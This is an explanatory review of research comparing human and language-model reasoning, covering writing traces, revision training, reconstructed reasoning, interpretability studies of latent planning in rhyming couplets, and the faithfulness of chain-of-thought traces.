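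| Models compared | WritingBench | HelloBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, two versions | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, two settings | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

In all three rows, the mathematics scores differed greatly with and without reasoning, while the writing scores barely differed. Only the middle row compares a model with itself, using different instructions to turn reasoning on or off. The other two rows compare models trained differently, so something other than reasoning could explain part of their differences.

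The two scores are hard to compare directly because an AIME score is the percentage of problems solved, while a WritingBench score is another model's rating of the text. A one-point gain on WritingBench could mean that reasoning added little, or that the judge gives similar ratings to essays that a careful reader would find quite different. These are also open-weight models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Liu and colleagues report a WritingBench score of 85.87 for GPT-5 but don't compare it with GPT-5 answering directly.

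To find out what the models were doing in their traces, Liu and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort passages into five types:

- **Verification** checks a step or a result, as in confirming that a story is in the first person and under 500 words.
- **Backtracking** means noticing an error or dead end and changing course, as when the model realises that it forgot a question and must rewrite the ending.
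- **Subgoal setting** divides the task into smaller parts.
- **Backward chaining** starts from the desired result and works out what would lead to it.
- **Summarisation** takes stock of what is done and what remains.

Claude also judged whether each passage helped the model reach a correct or high-scoring answer. In the mathematics traces, verification and backtracking played a large part in reaching correct answers. The writing traces consisted mainly of subgoal setting, which is planning in Flower and Hayes's terms, and contained little verification or backtracking, which are forms of reviewing.

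Writing a draft while thinking, and not just a plan, matters more for a model than for a person, who can go back and change a sentence. A model only adds to the end of its text, so it can revise an essay before the user sees it only by writing a draft in its trace and then a different version as its answer. If the trace contains only a plan, the essay the user sees is a first draft.

Outlines improved students' writing in experiments by Kellogg and by Limpo and Alves, so it is surprising that the models' plans helped so little. Perhaps the models could already organise an essay conventionally without a written plan, or perhaps the judges gave little credit for better organisation.

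Claude labelled passages by how they read. If a model writes "let me check that this answers the question" and then carries on as before, a labeller might still count the passage as verification. Claude also judged which passages helped by reading the traces. It would be a firmer test to remove a passage and have the model continue without it.

### Training a model to revise

Liu and colleagues then tried to teach models to review their own writing. Their method uses two models, a writer and a judge. The writer produces a draft, and the judge scores it against a list of criteria and comments on its faults. The writer rewrites these comments as if they were its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and then revises the draft. If the score goes up, the researchers keep the revision as training material. The cycle repeats until the draft is good enough or the process reaches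 a set limit.

The thoughts in this material therefore respond to real faults in real drafts, but a second model found the faults. The published algorithm includes the first draft and all the reflections in the finished trace but omits the drafts in between, so a later reflection may be about a draft that is missing from the trace.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 3,000 such examples and followed this with reinforcement learning. One form of the reward depended on the reflections as well as the finished text. If Rₐ is the reward for the text and Rₚ the reward for the reflections, the total was

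R = 0.25Rₐ + 0.75Rₚ.

A judge model compared the text with a good reference text, and Rₐ was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each reflection scored +1 if it identified a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final text. Otherwise it scored −1. Rₚ was the average of these scores, but a text that lost received no reward for its reflections.

Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 71.84 to 80.71 after training on the examples, and to 83.80 after reinforcement learning with this reward. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the final texts without the thinking, it scored 76.70, so better examples of finished writing account for more than half of the first gain. Training on ordinary reasoning traces from a larger Qwen model gave 78.82, about two points less than training on traces with reflection and revision.

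The researchers also had a model classify the revisions that improved the texts. On WritingBench, about 70 per cent were general improvements, such as making a passage clearer or more complete, and 20 per cent corrected errors of fact or logic. Such corrections made up 35 per cent for research reports, where the model had source material to check its statements against. The training left mathematics scores about the same.

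Most of the evidence for better writing comes from model judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria used in training, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the rewards, and a separate model trained for the purpose scored the WritingBench texts. Using a different judge for the test makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned to produce what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly. But the judges could share biases that human readers lack, such as giving higher scores to longer or more thorough answers.

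Liu and colleagues had three human experts review model judges' evaluations of 100 responses, and the experts agreed with about 90 per cent of the evaluations. But they saw each judge's score and reasons before deciding whether they agreed, which may have influenced them. Asking them to score the responses independently would have been a harder test. The check also concerned the training criteria, so it does not show that readers would prefer the trained model's essays.

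### Thinking reconstructed from finished texts

In other studies, researchers started from a finished text and invented the thinking that might have led to it. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) did this by computer for 20,000 examples in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*. Some of their texts were stories that people had posted online in response to a prompt. Others were classic works from Project Gutenberg, for which GPT-4o invented prompts.

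The method depends on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text y of N tokens, written in response to a request x after a reasoning trace z, it is

PPL(y | x, z) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where the sum runs over the tokens of y. Perplexity is low when the model would have given each token a high probability. Wang and colleagues looked for a trace z that made the perplexity of the known text as low as possible, on the theory that a good plan for a story should make the story easier to predict.

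A model first wrote a rough plan. Then, with the finished text in view, it went through the plan one segment at a time and proposed more detailed versions of each. A program kept the version that gave the lowest perplexity. The researchers instructed the model not to copy from the text and encouraged it to use phrases such as "Hmm...maybe I can...". They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they called DeepWriter, on the requests, traces and texts, mixed with reasoning about mathematics, science and code.

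DeepWriter wrote better than an earlier open model of similar size, according to model judges, and came close to GPT-4o on some tests. To see what the traces contributed, Wang and colleagues trained versions without parts of the method. A version trained without the 20,000 examples scored much lower, but it lacked the stories as well as the reasoning, so the lower score is weak evidence about the traces. In a more useful comparison, they kept the texts but replaced the refined traces with the rough first plans. The score on academic and engineering writing fell from 72.20 to 66.72, which suggests that the content of the traces matters.

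Removing the instruction to use phrases such as "hmm" and "wait" lowered the score for literature and the arts from 70.57 to 62.04, but made little difference in several other categories. The words themselves may not explain the drop, because the instruction may also have led the model to consider more alternatives. Removing the instruction also changed the style of the traces. The model trained with these phrases often wrote "maybe", "hmm" and "let me think", while the one trained without them relied on "first", "next" and "goal is to". A hesitant tone in a trace can therefore come from an instruction a researcher gave to another model.

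In *COIG-Writer*, Li, Ying, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 university students to reconstruct how published Chinese texts in 51 genres might have been written. For each text, the students wrote a prompt that could have inspired it, then described a plausible series of decisions leading to it. Their descriptions included thoughts about revision, although the students had no access to the original writers' drafts. The dataset has 1,665 examples.

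People rather than models judged the results, without knowing which model had written which text. A Qwen model trained on these examples plus 20,000 general ones won 62.75 per cent of comparisons in Chinese, but only 46.46 per cent in English, against a model trained on the general examples alone. *COIG-Writer* attributes the Chinese result partly to the reasoning, which is meant to have taught the model narrative logic. But the study did not train a model on the same texts without the reasoning, so the improvement may simply have come from seeing 1,665 more examples of good Chinese writing. The lack of improvement in English is compatible with this explanation.

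People can learn from accounts of thinking that never happened as described, and reconstructed thinking may make a model a better writer in the same way. A mathematics textbook usually gives a proof as a tidy sequence of steps and leaves out the failed attempts that came before it, but students can still learn from the proof. A trace that connects a story's opening to its ending may likewise teach a model something about how stories fit together, even if the author never thought about it that way.

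A trained model's own traces can still be useful even if the traces it was trained on were invented. When DeepWriter gets a new request, it writes a trace before any finished story exists, and can then draw on that trace while writing the story.

The invented traces do undermine the inference from human-sounding text to human-like thinking. In one trace, DeepWriter writes "Wait, that's a bit too straightforward" and then decides to add some twists. If a person wrote this, it would suggest that they had imagined a version of the plot and rejected it. But DeepWriter learned to write such sentences from examples in which the plot already had the twists and nobody had rejected an earlier version. It might now write the sentence while really improving a plot, or it might write it because plots with twists tended to follow such sentences in training.

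The search for low perplexity raises a similar problem. A trace can make a story predictable by containing a good plan or by giving away details. The instruction not to copy makes giving away details less likely, but a trace could still paraphrase them. So some of the traces may be closer to summaries written in the style of plans.

### People and models on the same problems

Problem solving allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can give people and models the same problem. Psychologists and educators have long divided think-aloud transcripts into parts. The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld, for example, used episodes such as reading, analysis, exploration, planning, implementation and verification. He found that students often chose an approach soon after reading a problem and stuck with it even when it wasn't working, while an experienced mathematician kept considering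 whether to continue.

Researchers have since applied Schoenfeld's scheme to models. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) labels sentences and paragraphs from models' solutions to mathematics problems, and *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) uses similar labels to compare reasoning models with models that answer directly. These labels can describe how a long trace is organised, but Schoenfeld was mainly interested in the decisions between episodes, such as whether to abandon an approach. A trace may contain plenty of verification whose results make no difference to what the model does next.

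Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, made a larger comparison. They wrote 30 problems that need no specialist knowledge, ten of each of three kinds:

- **Story problems** are mathematical or scientific problems set in a story, with a definite answer.
- **Diagnosis problems** ask what is going wrong in a situation and what to do about it. In one, a close friend is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer messages.
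- **Case analyses** describe a situation with several interested parties and no single correct answer. Whether a town should close its main street to cars would be a question of this kind.

The researchers collected 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 people who solved the problems while thinking aloud, and 450 traces, one from each of 15 open-weight models on each problem. They used GPT-4.1 to score 28 elements of reasoning in every transcript and trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). They adjusted the scores for length because longer texts contain more elements.

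Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and most were more common there. People more often showed context awareness, which includes attention to circumstances and to other people, and self-awareness, which covers judgments about one's own knowledge and abilities. On the problem about the friend, one participant said quick replies mattered to them because they were reassuring. A model reached much the same diagnosis but wrote as an outside observer, listing the facts and working through them in order.

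Some of these differences may come from the way people talk. Li and colleagues point out that people thinking aloud tend to leave out steps they have practised often. A participant who checks a subtraction in a second may not mention it, whereas a model working in its trace has to write the calculation down. The greater density of the models' traces is therefore weak evidence that models reason more. The greater self-awareness in the human transcripts is more striking, because people expressed it more often even though they left other things out.

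The largest differences appeared when problems had no definite answer. The table gives the estimated change in each element's score between story problems and case analyses.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of particular steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation of overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Backtracking | −0.01 | −0.17 |

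People monitored their reasoning about as much on case analyses as on story problems, while models monitored theirs much less on case analyses. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' findings on writing tasks, although the two studies used different categories and labelling models. Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation. When a model checks its work during training on mathematics and code, it gets more correct answers and so more reward. This training doesn't reward a model for checking whether an argument about a main street is fair to shopkeepers.

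Li and colleagues also looked at the order of the elements in a much larger collection of model traces. Models most often began by working straight towards a solution, as they did in 45 per cent of their traces on diagnosis problems. The traces most likely to succeed began by picking out the relevant facts. Expert physicists similarly classify a problem by its underlying principles before solving it, whereas the models started more like novices, who go by its surface features.

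The models could take a different approach when told to. Li and colleagues turned the order of elements in successful traces into written advice for each kind of problem and put it before the question. For the five strongest models, accuracy on problems without definite answers rose by 9.7 percentage points on average. The five weakest did slightly worse overall with the advice. The stronger models evidently had abilities they did not use unprompted. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the advice and also supplied the reference answers for the problems without definite answers, so some of the gain could have come from making the responses more like Claude's.

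The same problem affects how the human attempts were graded. GPT-4.1 counted an attempt as correct if it rated it at least as good as a reference answer, which gave 507 correct attempts and 836 incorrect ones. For problems with no definite answer, the reference came from a model. A transcript of someone talking through a difficult case could easily look worse than a polished written response, even if the person's judgment was sound.

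### Trace length and thinking time

Researchers can also compare how much effort people and models spend on a problem, regardless of the traces' content. De Varda and co-authors, in a 2025 article in the journal *PNAS*, compared the length of reasoning models' traces with people's response times across seven reasoning tasks. Problems that took people longer also led to longer traces, and the same pattern held between tasks. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports a much weaker relationship, with correlations of at most 0.25, which account for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

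The results may not conflict, because the tasks were different. The *PNAS* study used tasks such as arithmetic, where some problems need many more steps than others and more steps take both people and models longer. The 2026 study used questions about how likely a conclusion was when the information given did not settle it, such as how likely it is that a shop lost customers, given that the town closed its street to cars. People can usually answer such questions quickly from experience, and no procedure determines how long the answer should take. If most of the questions take a similar amount of time, small differences in reading speed or hesitation can also hide any relationship between response time and trace length.

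People's response times and models' token counts are only rough equivalents. A response time includes reading the question and choosing a response, as well as any silent thinking. A token count leaves out the computation inside each forward pass but includes repeated checks that may have been unnecessary. Someone who finds a question hard might stare at it for a minute without having a new idea, while a model cannot pause without producing text.

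Even a strong correlation between the length of models' traces and the time people take would not settle whether they reason in the same way. Adding eight-digit numbers takes longer than adding two-digit numbers for a person using pencil and paper, a person using an abacus, and a model that writes out each column. The same sums would be hard for all three because longer numbers require more steps with each method. Trace length can therefore show that similar problems are demanding for people and models, but it reveals much less about how they solve them.

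### Corrections that carry through

A model arguing about the main street might write, "Wait, those accidents happened at the junction." It has fully corrected its argument only if it also changes any later paragraph that relied on the accidents.

Most measures in these studies would not distinguish this from a more superficial correction. A labeller looking for backtracking could count the sentence beginning "Wait" regardless of what followed it. The reward Liu and colleagues used is stricter, because it checks whether the planned change appears in the final text. Yet a model could satisfy it by deleting the sentence about accidents and leaving the later paragraph unchanged. The evidence suggests that models can learn to find and fix faults in a draft, at least by the standards of model judges. It is less clear whether they follow the consequences of a correction through the rest of an argument.

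The number of corrections is also a poor guide to whether they help. On the 30 shared problems, Li and colleagues found more backtracking and verification in models' correct traces than in their incorrect ones, with verification scoring 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones. Some of this gap could come from the mix of problems, since models checked their work most on story problems, which may also have been the easiest for them. In the larger collection of traces, backtracking on problems with a fixed procedure was instead associated with failure. A hard problem can cause both more backtracking and more wrong answers, even if each instance of backtracking is useful.

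Models and people could produce similar traces through different processes. Models learn from human text, but some of the similarity may also come from the problems themselves. The elements associated with success were largely the same for people and models, including breaking a problem into parts and focusing on relevant facts. Li and colleagues suggest that this may reflect what the problems demand of anyone who solves them.

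People's transcripts and models' traces differed most when the reasoning failed. The score for logical coherence was 1.81 in people's correct attempts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, while the gap in models was less than 0.2. People who were going wrong tended to lose track of their reasoning, and some said they were not good at this type of problem. Models usually continued to write coherently even when they were going wrong.

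This contrast may be exaggerated, because a transcript of hesitant speech can look less coherent than the thinking behind it. Still, it suggests that a model's trace can stay orderly whether or not the reasoning is working, perhaps because training on text has made orderly writing the default. A teacher can often hear where a student got lost, but someone reading a model's trace has less to go on and may need to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues propose doing this separately for each kind of element, for example by reversing the result of a check. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably did not rely on that check.

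## Whether models plan ahead before the words appear

People can keep an outline in mind without writing it down, and a model might do something similar inside its forward passes. Unlike an outline in a reasoning trace, an unwritten plan can be detected only by examining the network's internal activity. Most of this research uses rhyming couplets, because the first line of a couplet limits which words can end the second.

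### Forward and backward planning

In forward planning, a model represents a later word before reaching it, and this representation helps cause the word. In backward planning, the representation also affects the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call something planning only if it involves both. In their example, a model completes "The capital of Texas". It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so "Austin" probably had no effect on it. By contrast, if a model writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant", the later word has affected the earlier one.

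A model that produces one token at a time can still plan ahead. Each forward pass also computes many numbers at every position in the text, and later passes can use these through attention. Training adjusts the network to predict all the tokens in a text, so it can favour a calculation at one position that only becomes useful several words later. A model could produce the same rhyming couplet by choosing the final word before starting the second line, or by writing most of the line and then finding a word that rhymes.

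### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. When they asked it for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers built a second network that approximated the model's calculations but was easier to interpret. It had 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or sound. They traced the features that contributed to "rabbit", then altered the corresponding activity in the original model to check their explanation.

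Lindsey and colleagues had expected improvisation. Instead, they found important features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

1. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for words with a similar sound.
2. These activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line.
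4. The "rabbit" features also promoted "rabbit" itself at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Changing only the last word would have given "like a starving habit", so the planned word had evidently influenced the words before it. In another experiment, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, repeating this at different positions. The intervention affected the last word only at the line break.

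They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. With "rabbit" inserted, one line ended in "a timid hare", which suggests the feature stood for something closer to the animal than to the word.

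These experiments are good evidence of forward and backward planning in the poems where they worked. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased sample.

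### Where other models keep the rhyme

Claude's internal activity is not available to outside researchers, so later studies used open-weight models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 of them, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method called steering. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they recorded the model's activity at the end of 85 first lines with that sound. To move the model from one rhyme to another, they added

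v = 1.5 × (h̄₂ − h̄₁)

to its activity at one token, where h̄₁ is the average activity for the original sound and h̄₂ the average for the new one. They did this at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and let the model write the second line normally.

Steering changed the rhyme in all 23 models, and most produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. Steering was much worse at selecting a particular word. When Maar and colleagues used it to try to make two Gemma models choose between the rhyming words "night" and "light", it changed the probability by at most 20 per cent in the smaller model and 50 per cent in the larger. The models may therefore have been preparing a sound more than a specific word.

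In most models, steering worked at the last word of the first line but had little effect at the line break. The activity at "fright" must represent that word whether or not the model is planning, so altering it would also change the answer of a model that only looked back at the first line when it needed a rhyme. The line break has no sound of its own, so rhyme information there is better evidence that the model is planning ahead.

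Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two positions separately in three families of models. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect information in a network's activity. In the largest model of each family, the probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a similar line with a different ending. For example, when they replaced the activity at "fright" in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with the activity for "fear", a model that had begun its second line "and hoped that" continued with "someone would appear".

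The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activity in every layer at one position.

| Model | At the last word | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, although the other models also had the information there. At about layer 30 of 62, it stopped relying on the last word and began relying on the line break. Five attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, accounted for most of the transfer. The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, but Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma-3-27B responded to steering at the line break, as did Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

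### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in all 23 models they tested. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word, and gave them back to the model without the first line, so that nothing indicated a rhyme. If a model still tends to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", the earlier words in the line must lead towards that ending. Every model returned to the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance.

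The first line's subject could explain some of this, since a couplet about a bird's wing may mention singing anyway. Steering helps rule this out because it changes the rhyme without changing the first line. One model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" after a line ending in "wing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steered lines generally led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original.

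Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about Qwen-3 models, which were also among the 23. They changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the correct rhyme in normal use, so they did some forward planning. The words in between changed too, but these changes didn't seem to help the models reach the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model finish the line, still steering it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme equally well from the original line and the altered one.

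A difference between models can't fully explain this disagreement, because both groups studied Qwen-3. Their tests also differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, which pushed the model strongly toward the new rhyme whatever words came before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words in between could influence the ending. The second test is probably better at detecting a weak influence, while Hanna and Ameisen's result suggests that the influence in Qwen-3 is not strong.

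The two groups agree more about when the rhyme starts to affect the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 usually starts the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that track the approaching line ending direct the model's attention back to the sound in the first line. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of steering to two attention heads, which also acted mainly near the end of the line. Much of the backward planning in these models may therefore concern only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen did find features that prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

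The original carrot couplet does suggest a difference between models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it to Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that represented a later word, the target. Suppressing such a feature had to change the next token, change at least one more token before the target, and remove the target from the text. No feature met all three conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so the model seems to have improvised.

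This definition is stricter than the one Maar and colleagues used, and it would not count a plan that altered only a single token before the rhyme. But suppressing "habit" in Gemma changed none of the earlier words, whereas the same kind of intervention changed them in Claude. Differences in definition explain much of the disagreement about Qwen-3. The contrast between Claude and the small Gemma model is probably real, though the evidence for it comes from one poem.

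### Planning in sentences and programs

Rhyme is an unusual constraint, so researchers have also looked for planning in more ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose features they examined, reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". Turning such features off made the model worse at choosing "an", and making them five times stronger helped models that had been getting it wrong. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which is the more common word and perhaps the default.

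A model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing "an" would need no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. A model is less likely to store "is 1" as a unit, and they found planning features here too.

Maar and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a similar question about seven keys, four of which were lost. The correct continuation was "are 3", but steering at the question mark made the model write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the text themselves, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number other than by changing the verb. This was a favourable example, and across the whole test set steering changed the number to the intended one in at most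 9 per cent of cases.

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, using 60 short programming problems it could solve. In one, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, features for the later "1" were already active. Suppressing these features made the model close the bracket instead, and the program sorted the list incorrectly. The model apparently wrote the comma so that it could add the instruction containing the "1".

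By their criteria, the model planned in 13 of the 60 problems and improvised in 11. The others did not clearly fit either category, for instance because the later word also appeared in the question or because suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning. A model can plan and still produce a bad answer, as people can, and this one sometimes planned for the wrong thing. For a formula that needed a "2", it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it got the formula right once the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature.

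### Preparation or by-product

A model might seem to plan ahead when it is only predicting the next word, because information it computes for the present token may happen to help with later ones. Nainani and colleagues report that Wu, Morris and Levine, who examined this possibility in 2024, found little sign of information about later tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

A probe can find information about later words without showing that the model plans ahead. Ma and Rui's probes found the coming rhyme at the line break in models that made almost no use of it there. The probes may have detected information that attention had copied from the last word. Hanna and Ameisen make a similar point with a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later outputs, but the model would not need a plan to produce them.

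The by-product explanation is less convincing for Claude's couplet. The word "rabbit" is little help in predicting whether the second line should start with "His", yet its features were active at the line break, and suppressing them changed the rest of the line. Suppression is especially useful evidence because it removes something the model produced itself. An inserted representation may affect the model's output even if the model would never use such a representation in normal writing, a possibility Ma and Rui raise about their own results.

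None of these interventions shows why training produced the features. Representing a word such as "accountant" early helps the model choose between "a" and "an" now and produce the word itself one token later. In backward planning, the representation of a later word always helps to choose an earlier one, so preparing for the later word is hard to fully separate from representing it as a by-product of predicting the current token. The comparison with human writers depends more on whether the later word influences what comes before it, and in some cases it clearly does.

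### Paragraphs and arguments

There is limited evidence for unwritten plans that cover more than a line or a short piece of code. Hanna and Ameisen describe two studies of longer text. Dong and colleagues used probes to predict features of a story from a model's activity before it started writing, and Pochinkov recovered the topic of a coming paragraph from the activity just before it. These studies show that some information about the text is available early. But a request for a ghost story already indicates a good deal about what will follow, and neither study tested whether changing the supposed plan would change the text.

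Exact words are harder to predict. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the next few tokens of general text better than word frequencies alone, but this advantage was gone by eight tokens ahead. The result doesn't rule out planning on a larger scale, since a model could have a rough plan for a paragraph without having chosen its words. But it suggests that couplets are a special case, because a model can infer from the rhyme both where an important word will come and roughly what it will be.

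For the essay about closing the main street to cars, researchers could look for a representation of the exemption for delivery vans while the model is still writing the opening paragraph. If they suppressed that representation, a model with a plan might stop preparing for the exemption, for example by objecting to all traffic instead of only through traffic. This would show only that the model carries out a plan it already has, whereas human writers also change their goals partway through.

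Newer models may plan further ahead than the models in these studies. During ordinary training on text, a model always continues from words that someone else wrote, so it never has to continue from text that it planned badly itself. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own words, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan. Current reasoning models have had much more reinforcement learning than the models in the couplet experiments, but nobody has yet shown that it led them to plan whole arguments internally.

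### How far ahead speakers plan

People do not always know how a sentence will end when they start it. Ferreira and Swets studied this in *How Incremental Is Language Production?* (2002) by having people work out sums and say the answers, sometimes at the end of a sentence beginning "The answer is". Harder sums made people start later, even when the answer came last. If they had planned only a word or two ahead, they could have started at once and done the sum while saying the first words. Under a deadline, people started sooner and did some of the calculation while speaking. Speakers can therefore plan further ahead or improvise more, depending on how much time they have.

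Gemma-2-2B also planned in some tasks and improvised in others, but Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when it did each. The resemblance to human speakers is loose, because a speaker can stay silent until the sum is finished, whereas a model has to prepare while reading the prompt or writing other words. A model with a reasoning trace can delay its answer by writing more of the trace. The couplet experiments tested models without this extra time, so they are closer to speech under a deadline than to composing a poem.

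### Holding a thought without writing it

More recent work from Anthropic suggests that a model can represent several concepts without writing them down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of internal representations that Claude models can report, control and use in reasoning. Most of the models' other processing is more automatic. The researchers found the set with a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens looks for a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. The researchers call the space these patterns form the J-space.

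The patterns can affect an answer without appearing in it. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an experiment in which Claude had to work out how many legs an animal has. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, replacing the pattern for a planned rhyme changed how the line ended, which supports the earlier evidence of forward planning through a different method. When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer compose rhymes, summarise text or make multi-step inferences.

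Claude can also keep a concept active on request. *No Space Like J-Space*, by thezvi, reports that when researchers told Claude to think about something unrelated to its task, the concept appeared in the J-space while Claude continued the task. This is a little like a writer remembering a point to make later while finishing the current sentence, but it doesn't show that Claude can keep a concept active through a whole essay. The J-space typically holds about 25 concepts at once, though the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene estimates that perhaps six are distinct, because many overlap.

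The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that all the results depend on the J-space being a sensible thing to measure, and that such experiments are very hard to control. The criticism is mainly about consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience. The swaps are still useful evidence about planning because they change what the model writes. Suppressing the whole space is harder to interpret because it disrupts many abilities at once, so the loss of rhyming could come from damage to something other than a plan.

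The technique is also better at finding a planned word than a planned argument, because each pattern corresponds to a word or a simple concept. While a model was opening its essay about the main street, the lens might reveal "deliveries", but it would be much harder to tell from this whether the model was going to raise the shopkeepers' objection, answer it, or just mention vans.

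## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Notes can help a person write an essay and can show someone else how the writer reached a conclusion, but they do not always do both. Private shorthand may be useful only to the writer, and a clear list of reasons may have been written after the writer decided what to say. A model's reasoning trace could similarly improve the answer without being a good record of how the model reached it. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that it shows what led to the answer. Whether a trace is faithful is a separate question from whether its content helps the model answer.

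### Content, wording and extra computation

A model that writes a long trace runs many more forward passes before it answers, and on certain synthetic tasks these extra passes help even when the trace is only a row of dots. Some of the improvement on real problems could come from this extra computation. Some could also come from features of the text unrelated to its meaning, such as whether a list has bullets or numbers, if training happened to make those features useful.

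Researchers tested both possibilities in 2025 on an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 10,000 traces in which the model had correctly solved a math problem and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases, then tested both on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The two copies scored almost the same. Copies trained to leave the trace empty, or to fill it by counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly.

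Counting to 3,000 also takes thousands of forward passes, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain why the real traces helped. Paraphrases were about as useful as the originals, so the exact wording can't have mattered much either. Most likely the content helped, including the calculations and intermediate results. In the same comparison, weaker base models scored much lower overall but again did about as well with paraphrases as with originals.

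The paraphrases kept the numbers and the order of the steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the calculations from that of the sentences around them. One published example suggests that some of those sentences matter less than the calculations. The model correctly found that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then wrote that it would double-check. The paraphrase replaced this with "This is wrong". If such distortions were common, the new copy learned to solve problems about equally well from traces with false comments about how the work was going.

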